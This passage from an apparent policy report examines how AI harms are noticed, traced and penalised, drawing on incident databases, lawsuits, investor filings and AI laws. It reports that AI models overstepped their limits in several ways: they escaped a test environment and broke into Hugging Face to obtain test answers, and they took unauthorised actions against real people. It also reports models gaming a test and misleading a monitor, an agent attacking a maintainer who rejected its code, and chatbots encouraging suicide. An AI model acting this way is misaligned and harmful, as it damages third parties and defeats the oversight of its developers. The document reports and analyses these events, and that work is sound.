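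Medical malpractice is the closest comparison for traceable harm, and the most discouraging one for people who expect lawsuits to make products safer. It fits a hospital that relies on a diagnostic model better than it fits the company that built the model. A developer's correction reaches every user at once, so one suit against a developer could do more good than suits against many doctors, if the developer fixes the fault rather than adding disclaimers.

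Diffuse harm appears slowly, like occupational disease, and is similar in scale to workplace injury. Inspections reduced injuries without workers having to sue, but OSHA first had to know where people were getting hurt. It surveyed about 80,000 workplaces a year and required them to keep injury logs. Johnson and colleagues (2023) calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using such data better. An agency inspecting companies that screen job applicants with AI would need a similar count of wrongful rejections to choose which ones to visit.

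Publicity is better suited to deterring large developers than their customers. There are few large developers, they read the same news, and their staff can easily find work elsewhere, so the staff may have something like the bargaining power that made the press releases effective. But the unionized workers were protecting themselves from injury, while engineers at an AI company are usually not the people its product harms. Engineers may still object to harm done to strangers, but Johnson's evidence doesn't show how strongly. A small deployer that few people have heard of would also have little to fear from bad press.

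None of these studies observed a catastrophe, and this kind of evidence could hardly settle the matter for AI. Even across 13,251 dangerous workplaces, the 3% reduction in injuries that researchers found was not quite statistically significant. No such comparison is possible with a handful of leading AI developers and no past disasters to count. The Texas rule is the closest model for AI, since it stopped firms from operating unless someone else would cover their risks. But those insurers could look at a driller's record before setting a price. An insurer asked to cover a $1 trillion AI accident would have no such record, and might refuse everyone or charge premiums that had little to do with how careful each developer was.

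## Incident records and the chance that an AI harm is noticed and traced

OSHA could send inspectors to the most dangerous workplaces because employers had to keep logs of injuries. Nobody keeps a comparable log for AI. Researchers who want to know how often AI systems hurt people rely mainly on two public collections of news stories, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both contain only a fraction of all AI harms. The reasons they miss the rest give some idea of how often a company can expect anyone to notice a harm and trace it to the company's product.

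### How the two databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers to submit articles about AI systems that allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a distinct incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Contributors had made 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people.

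The OECD monitor is much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Language models, not human editors, sort clusters of news articles into these categories. The system groups articles only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a death in March and a lawsuit over it in August can be counted as two incidents. The count also includes some general articles about trends.

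The number of incidents a database records can depend heavily on how it collects them. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from a third collection called AIAAIC, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, which may have moved some cases from one source to another, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

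According to Mengesha and colleagues, a count of incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how much people use AI, and how dangerous each use is. Suppose a database gains 100 incidents one year and 300 the next. If use doubled and journalists became one and a half times as likely to cover each case, the count would triple even if each use was no more dangerous.

Better data makes it possible to estimate a rate of reported crashes for driverless cars, but nobody could attempt a similar calculation for most AI products. The US road safety regulator requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes, and it received 537 relevant reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of reports nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The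 mileage is an extrapolation from industry figures, and several companies may report the same crash.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to reach a public database. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the job applicant rejected by a faulty screening model.

| Filter | What has to happen | How the applicant's case could drop out |
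|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can tell that harm occurred | The rejection looks ordinary |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | The applicant blames a human recruiter |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The employer deletes old scores |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A settlement forbids the applicant to talk |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a small local newspaper covers the story |
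| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The article describes a pattern, not an event |

If each of the six filters lets through 70% of the cases that reach it, about 12% of harms (0.7⁶) end up in the database. The 70% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured most of the real figures. At 90% per filter, 53% of harms would reach the database, and at 50%, fewer than 2% would. One filter can keep out most harms even if the other five let most cases through. If people notice only 5% of harms and every later filter lets through 90%, the database receives about 3%.

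Some harms are also more likely than others to pass these filters. A shocking reply from an American chatbot has a good chance of being recorded if it goes viral. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises applicants from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single claimant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the problem.

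Harms that build up slowly are the least likely to be noticed and traced. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so a gradual loss of human creativity, for example, is unlikely to appear in either. Li and colleagues found that most of the incidents harmed people other than the system's user. That makes the harm harder to trace, since someone whose face appears in a fake video has no chat log and may not know which program produced it.

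A legal sanction requires a different and longer chain of steps. A victim can sue without press coverage or a database entry, but can't sue "an AI". Tracing the harm means recognising that AI was involved, identifying the company and obtaining a record that will stand up in court. Counting these separately turns the five steps from harm to payment into seven. If 70% of cases got through each step, about 8% of harms would lead to payment.

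The share of harms recorded in a database may be higher or lower than the share that cost a company money. A company may quietly settle over an injury that no journalist heard about, while the victim of a widely reported fake video may have nobody to sue if its maker is anonymous.

### Recorded cases and estimated totals

Mengesha and colleagues tested their method by estimating how often in a year chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users raise the subject. No public source counts these conversations, so they combined several partial ones. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had also published how its models performed in challenging conversations of this kind. The researchers assumed that other chatbots and their users were similar, and multiplied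 these figures by the estimated number of American users.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

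The estimates suggest that each conversation became safer, but the total number of bad responses rose because many more people were using chatbots. The sixfold increase in the AI Incident Database, viewed alone, could give the impression that chatbots had become far more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues are only moderately confident in their explanation. Their statistical model gives a 59% probability that risk fell while use grew, and a 32% probability that the data cannot show whether risk rose or fell.

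The 12 entries for 2025 amount to about one for every 330,000 of the estimated 4 million bad responses. This ratio doesn't measure how often serious injuries go unnoticed, because most bad responses presumably injured nobody. Only six of the entries concern individual people, and the rest are safety tests or general reports. The 4 million estimate may also be too high. If OpenAI's challenging conversations were harder than typical ones, its models probably did better in everyday use.

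Even so, outsiders could make the estimate only because OpenAI had chosen to publish its figures. AI companies are best placed to count these harms, but they would also have to pay for them. As of May 2026, Google had not published the equivalent share for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

Fraud is a useful comparison because the victims usually know they have lost money. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 found that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer complaints organisation. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. If the old rate still held, there would be roughly 1.5 million victims.

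About 4,400 of those complaints, or 6%, mentioned AI, although 85% of the complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Some victims may never have learned whether the face on their screen was real, and others may not have mentioned it. The AI Incident Database contains 21 matching incidents for the year. Most victims do not complain, and those who do rarely mention AI, so complaints would rarely link the harm to a developer whose tool helped the scammers.

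### Which incidents draw a response

Publicity affected neighbouring firms in the OSHA studies, so news coverage of an AI incident might put pressure on the company responsible. Richards, Benn and Zilka (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025) looked for signs of such pressure in 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to tag official public responses from the companies or people allegedly responsible. They had tagged 163 news reports, covering 48 incidents, or 5% of the total.

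Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports and found that only five fitted the definition. One was a blog post that Microsoft published after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. None of the five explained in any detail what the company had learned or would change. Many of the others recorded reactions from victims, campaigners or lawmakers, or quoted a spokesperson who blamed somebody else. For example, after a hospital system for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer said that customers could adjust it.

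Incidents with a known developer and deployer were not more likely to get a response. A single company had both built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with a response.

In the anonymous cases, about 80% of which involved deepfakes, the responses came from people other than the wrongdoers. When fake nude images of pupils circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, parents organised, police investigated and politicians proposed new laws, partly because the victims had so little legal recourse. The comparison shows that naming a company in a news story is not enough to make it respond.

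Richards and colleagues suggest that pressure from regulators and the status of the victim matter more. In three of the seven cases where a company harmed its own users and a response followed, authorities had used existing laws against the company. Microsoft answered Tay's users with a blog post, but when one of its products harmed an organisation, it began a formal investigation within a month. The suggestion is tentative because it rests on a handful of cases.

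The sample is also biased. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, nearly all the reports are in English, and a few volunteers submit many of them. Richards and colleagues therefore make no claims about AI incidents in general. A missing response is weak evidence that a company felt no pressure, because a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to say little in public. The database has no systematic record of private settlements or product changes.

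### Searching social media for AI misbehaviour

News stories are a poor source for technical failures that cause no serious harm. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) instead looked at what people post about their own AI systems. It studied "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its users or developers do not want, and related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions.

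Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3.39 million posts from X, dated between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. Each mentioned AI, used words that suggested misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded the obviously irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. A stronger model then read the remaining posts and screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that the post gave clear evidence and that an ordinary error was a less likely explanation. In total, 895 posts scored 5 or higher, and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

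Most of these scored near the threshold, with 516 at exactly 5 and only one at 8. In that case, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who helps maintain widely used software, after he rejected its contribution. In an encouraging but small test on 52 posts, the language model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not conclude that AI systems became more inclined to misbehave. Several companies released more capable agents during those months, more people gave them real work, and users may have become better at documenting problems.

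The researchers think the true number of cases is almost certainly higher than 698, but they can't estimate by how much without the developers' own monitoring data. Cases go uncounted because professionals often can't share work transcripts, less technical users may not recognise what they are seeing, and many people don't use X. The researchers found only a small fraction of their cases in the AI Incident Database. Other errors push the count up, since some screenshots may be fake and an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions. The study is therefore better evidence that such behaviour happens than of its frequency.

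The people who posted could easily notice and trace the harm because they saw the damage, knew which product had caused it and had a transcript. Their losses were mostly small or recoverable, although one user lost the entire contents of a drive, including years of photographs. Few would find it worthwhile to sue over harms of this size, even when they are easy to trace.

### Two near misses in July 2026

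Two events in July 2026 show how the most serious near misses come to light. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards turned off. The models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, so this was a near miss only compared with the much greater damage such models could do.

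Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it publicly. The following week, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and that its security team had also noticed the unusual activity. Signs of trouble had appeared inside OpenAI well before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI and two independent research firms published fuller reports on August 26, but OpenAI had still not disclosed everything, according to Forlini's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

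The attack was traced within about a week of Hugging Face's announcement because OpenAI had its own records to check. Attackers who ran a model on their own computers would have had no reason to come forward. OpenAI's review also found that its models had entered four accounts on other services, and the company promised to notify the owners.

Hugging Face seems an ideal plaintiff, because its injury was clear and OpenAI had admitted its part. But its chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Companies that depend on good relations with the largest developers may be reluctant to sue them. Politicians reacted faster, and two members of Congress introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns within two days of OpenAI's announcement, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

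The second event took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On July 28, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test. It contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the activity had started on July 25, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted in Willison (2026). AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations 19 times, across 10 of 122 test runs.

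In one of these actions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The developer rejected it, and AISI has found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Cyber Daily reports that AISI published its account on August 4. The developer could protect the project without needing to know where the code came from, but only AISI could see that the same test had produced 18 other actions.

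Both events came to light within days, but four similar incidents at Anthropic did not. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 old transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. The search missed the fourth, from January, which staff found in August while gathering files for an outside investigation. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. On July 29, an outside testing firm, Irregular, told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the public internet during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

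Of six incidents (the break-in at Hugging Face, the AISI test and Anthropic's four cases), people noticed two promptly. The true proportion may be lower, because the total leaves out incidents that nobody has found. The sample is also unusually favourable, since each incident took place in a test that kept full transcripts.

Even complete records didn't settle why the models acted as they did. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's stated reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A plaintiff trying to prove negligence would also have to establish why the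 models acted as they did, probably with less access to the evidence.

### Rough odds for each class of harm

No study has measured how often people notice AI harms and trace them to a company. The percentages below are guesses that cover only noticing and tracing, the first two of the five steps from harm to payment. Only the last column contains measurements.

| Class of harm | Noticed (guess) | Traced, once noticed (guess) | Both | Closest measurement |
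|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 80–99% | 30–90% | 24–89% | Driverless-car crash reports, with no count of unreported crashes |
| Diffuse | 1–20% | 5–50% | 0.05–10% | 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained, before generative AI |
| Catastrophic | Nearly 100% | 10–80% | 10–80% | None for a disaster; prompt detection in two of six near misses |

When a harm can be traced, the main uncertainty is whether anyone looks at the record. Relatives will notice a death, but they may never open the chatbot on the person's phone, or the company may have deleted the conversation by the time they ask for it.

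The range for diffuse harm is wide because these harms vary so much. An auditor who tests a hiring model can easily identify its maker, so the hard part is getting anyone to run the test. With false news, people may notice the overall problem but be unable to link any part of it to one company. Companies have little reason to look for such harms, and the study of their filings with the US securities regulator found that they seldom warned investors about them.

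Everyone would notice a catastrophe, so the odds depend on whether it can be traced. The high end assumes that a single developer's model was responsible and that its logs survived, as in the July incidents. The low end assumes something closer to the imagined blackout, which involved several models, a human attacker and a six-year gap between a model's release and the disaster.

If a court used damages multipliers to offset only these first two steps, the ranges would imply a multiplier of about 1.1 to 4 for traceable harm, 1.3 to 10 for catastrophic harm and 10 to 2,000 for diffuse harm. Accounting for the remaining steps, from suing to collecting, would raise all three ranges. A judge could use the facts of a case to justify a multiplier within the range for traceable harm, but the range for diffuse harm is so wide that any choice within it would be hard to defend.

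## Lawsuits against AI companies and what the companies changed

The best-documented lawsuits over traceable AI harm concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. Relatives or survivors noticed the harm, traced it to one company and sued, often within months. If liability changes what AI companies do, some of the first signs should appear in these cases. No jury appears to have decided one by December 2026, so the companies have been reacting to the prospect of a judgment and to the attention the suits drew.

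### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. She sued the company and Google in a Florida federal court that October. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output as speech. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. The ruling was narrower than that headline. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the court treated the chatbot as a product only where the claims concerned its design, such as its default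 settings or missing safeguards, and not the ideas in its messages. A family could therefore sue because a chatbot had no way to end a conversation about suicide, but probably not because it expressed a gloomy opinion.

No trial tested that distinction. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement presumably cost them money, but other developers cannot tell how much. No appeals court has ruled on whether the judge was right.

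### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

In their original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the Raines seek damages and court-ordered safeguards for minors. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to make people emotionally dependent on it, through features including a memory for personal details, human-like expressions of empathy and a tendency to agree with the user. They also allege that Altman bypassed safety procedures to launch the model sooner, and they link the launch to a rise in OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion.

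MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge who coordinated the California cases paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. At a hearing in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects the litigation to last for years. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits by December.

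A central question for the California court is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which is how courts have typically treated software, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). If OpenAI wins this point, the families will lose their strict liability claims and have to prove negligence.

OpenAI faces similar claims in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case about a murder-suicide while a related state case continued, because he doubted that the state case would settle every issue (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Defending the two cases costs the company money even if it wins both.

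Some of the newer plaintiffs are survivors, who can testify about what happened to them. A California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in October 2026, say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, filed a third suit at the same time for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April.

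A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, claiming that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had reinforced his delusions about her. The following Monday a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order cost OpenAI almost nothing, but it took effect at once, whereas the Raines were still waiting for a trial fifteen months after they sued. Such orders can help only when someone can point to a danger before the harm happens.

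### Suits by states

Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. Its 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and the state's attorney general wants to hold Altman personally liable. Stan (2026) estimates in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that the penalties could run into billions of dollars. Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued on October 14. They share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but they filed separately, so nine state courts may consider similar claims in parallel (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

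The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. This charge may avoid the hardest part of the families' cases, because a state that sues over misleading claims does not usually have to prove that the product caused a particular death. The weakness of this approach is that a company can respond by promising less instead of making its product safer.

A state can also sue when a victim has reasons not to. The eight complaints cite the July break-in at Hugging Face, whose chief executive had thanked OpenAI. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

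### Safety changes and the pressures behind them

Each company announced safety changes on the day the first major lawsuit over a death was filed against it. The table lists their later changes alongside the other pressures they faced at the time.

| Date | Lawsuits | Safety changes | Laws, regulators and press |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI (22nd) | Character.AI announces new protections for minors (22nd) | *New York Times* article on Setzer's death (23rd) |
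| May 2025 | Judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI (26th) | OpenAI publishes its post on safeguards (26th) | Wide press coverage |
| September 2025 | | OpenAI announces parental controls (2nd) and launches them (29th) | Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into seven companies, including both of these (11th) |
| October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s (29th) | California enacts a law on companion chatbots (13th) |
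| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | | |
| January 2026 | Character.AI agrees to settle with Garcia | | |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | | |
| October 2026 | Eight more states and five private plaintiffs or groups sue OpenAI | | |

The same-day announcements are fairly good evidence that a lawsuit can prompt a company to make a public statement, but it is harder to tell what prompted the larger changes. OpenAI's new controls let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if it detects distress, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI launched them about a month after the suit, but federal regulators had opened their inquiry in between. Character.AI took its most drastic step a year after Garcia sued and sixteen days after California's law. It may have feared a jury, the new law, worse publicity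 or all three.

Meta changed its chatbots without facing such a suit. In August 2025 it set them to stop discussing suicide and romance with teenagers, two weeks after Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed romantic conversations with children. Publicity and political anger seem to have been enough to prompt the change, though Meta may also have expected lawsuits. OpenAI's response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting also suggests that public pressure can prompt a company to respond before it is sued. Altman apologised publicly for not alerting the police, and the families sued the following week, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents them and the Raines.

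Announcements are also a poor measure of safety. The estimate in the previous section suggests that chatbots handled conversations about suicide better in 2025 than in 2024, but it compares whole years, so some of the improvement probably came before the Raines sued. Mathias Habib's conversations about suicide took place in March and April 2026, about six months after OpenAI launched its parental controls. His father told reporters that the family had not been worried about ChatGPT, and controls that parents have to switch on do little for families who see no danger. His death alone is not enough to tell whether such deaths became rarer.

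Damages alone could plausibly give companies a financial reason to add some safeguards but not others. Suppose a chatbot company expects 50 claims, with a 60% chance of paying $10 million on each in three years' time. At the 12% discount rate used earlier, those claims cost it about $214 million today. A safeguard that would have prevented half of them would save about $107 million, probably far more than the engineers' time would cost. But if the safeguard also made the chatbot less engaging and reduced the company's $20 billion in yearly revenue by 1%, it would cost $200 million a year. If damages were its only concern, the company would add parental controls and keep the features that hold users' attention. Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chats with minors, so it probably feared more than the expected damages.

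### Why these plaintiffs could sue

Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots involve an identifiable victim, a saved transcript and a single provider. In their suit against OpenAI, the Raines can quote time-stamped messages from their son's last hours. OpenAI trained the model, built the app and ran the service, so it can't easily blame another company.

Even with all three features, a family may take months to learn what happened. Lebanese investigators examined Mathias Habib's devices, and his parents say they had no information for three months. If he had used a model running on his own computer, no provider would have had a copy of the conversations, and wiping the disk could have destroyed the only evidence.

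A case is harder when the victim is not the user. In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment and denied that it had a duty to warn. The widow who brought the suit argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The victim and the provider are both known, but she still has to show that OpenAI should be liable for a crime someone else committed.

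Diffuse harm usually lacks all three features. A voter who believes a false story may never learn that it was false, and did not talk to the model that wrote it. Other models may have written similar stories, so no single transcript would explain the voter's belief.

Some diffuse harms do reach court, usually because a law defines the wrong and a company treats everyone the same way. In October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a class action against OpenAI, alleging that it collected children's data. Each child's loss is small, but lawyers can combine the claims because the practice was the same for all. Meta settled an earlier privacy case in Illinois for $650 million, which a court approved in early 2021, and switched off face recognition on Facebook that November, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. Illinois law sets a fixed sum for each violation, so nobody had to prove how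 much a stored face scan had hurt them. No comparable law covers a slow decline in the quality of public information.

A catastrophe would have many identifiable victims but might lack the other two features. In the imagined blackout, lawyers would need years-old logs from several developers, and they would face the same obstacle as the Florida widow because attackers caused the damage.

Chatbot harms also recur, which lets companies learn from early cases. OpenAI could study Adam Raine's conversations and change the product before most of the later conversations in these suits took place. A company may not get that chance after a catastrophe, because the first one could bankrupt it.

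### Causation and misuse

In November 2025, OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. It said that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The family and the company draw opposite conclusions from the same transcript, which can establish what ChatGPT wrote but not what Adam would have done without it.

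Statistics alone would not help the family much. If a chatbot raised suicides among teenagers with similar histories by half, for example, the chance that it had caused any particular death would be one in three, and every family would lose, like the patients in the triage example. With a transcript, the family can argue about one person's last months instead of an average. US courts have also been reluctant to blame one party for another's suicide, which they have traditionally regarded as an independent act.

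The 100 referrals can support either side. OpenAI presents them as a safeguard that worked as intended. The family can reply that the system repeatedly detected the danger and still continued the conversation, and their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline without stopping it. If a court accepts the family's argument, ignoring repeated warnings would cost companies more. They could respond by ending such conversations sooner or by detecting fewer of them.

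The Habib family's lawyers seem to have prepared for this defence. Their press release stresses that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. An epilepsy case from October 2026 could be harder to prove. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, a woman's parents say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. There may be a record of the schedule, but people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even when they take their medicine.

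OpenAI's other main defence is that Adam misused ChatGPT. Its terms forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone to bypass its protections or use it for self-harm (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to act. He also says OpenAI twice changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, so that ChatGPT would engage in discussions of self-harm (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

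If courts fully accepted the misuse defence, liability would hardly deter anyone in this area, because a company can easily forbid a use in its terms. US product law generally expects manufacturers to plan for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it would find it hard to call such use unforeseeable in any later death. That gave the company a legal reason to keep the figure private.

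### What companies tell their investors

A listed company that expects to pay for a harm should warn its investors, who can sue over misleading statements. The most thorough study of whether AI companies give such warnings, by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that they warn about most system failures but almost no harms to society.

The study used 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 securities filings by 328 companies that had built or deployed the systems involved. A language model assigned each incident and each passage about AI risk in the filings to one of 24 types. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed reports both before and after the incident.

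In 55% of the 1,901 cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident. In 50%, it mentioned the risk neither before nor after. Companies added the missing risk afterward in only 5% of all cases, and they reported the incident itself in fewer than 2%. In its annual report of January 2026, for instance, Meta warned about errors and security problems with AI agents, but Allmendinger and colleagues point out that it did not acknowledge that such problems had already happened.

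The 55% depends partly on how strictly one matches incidents to warnings. The share of incidents that companies mentioned neither before nor after fell from 50% to 42% when the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and was still 26% when they counted a warning about any AI harm as a match.

Companies' warnings about some harms have improved over time. The table shows the share of incidents whose type the company did not mention before or after the incident.

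| Type of harm | Earlier incidents | Recent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security breaches | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that demean a group | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Warnings about several kinds of harm rose together after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. New laws also arrived in that period, and Allmendinger and colleagues say their data can't separate the causes, though they suspect a common shock more than any single rule. A victim of discrimination can complain or sue, while almost nobody can sue over disinformation. The table therefore fits the idea that companies warn about harms that someone can make them pay for, but the study did not measure what any incident cost.

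A warning also doesn't prove that a company has become more careful. After the US securities regulator issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of breaches regardless of their actual risk, and the warnings became less useful for predicting breaches. Companies may likewise add a general paragraph about AI because their lawyers advise it.

The study's most relevant category for chatbots is overreliance and unsafe use. Tesla warns investors about such risks from its driver-assistance systems, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly don't mention them for their chatbots. One chatbot death may have too little financial effect on a company as large as Alphabet to matter to its investors. The study leaves out OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, so it can't show whether the lawsuits have changed OpenAI's expectations.

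## Penalties and reporting duties in AI laws and bills

Families who sue over a chatbot death have to prove that the chatbot caused it. A safety law can avoid that problem by fining a company for a missing report or a broken safety promise, even if no one was harmed. California was the first US state to pass a broad law of this kind for developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review.

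### What the laws punish

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report certain incidents to the state. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

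SB 53 does not penalize causing harm itself, so a developer whose model kills people owes nothing under the law if it reports the deaths truthfully and on time and has followed its own framework. Each company writes its own framework, so it can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, but the fine applies only to large ones, which CalMatters (2025) describes as those making $500 million a year. A smaller developer that hides an incident therefore breaks the law without risking this fine.

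New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted SB 315. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU AI Act allows much larger fines. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained this power only in August 2026.

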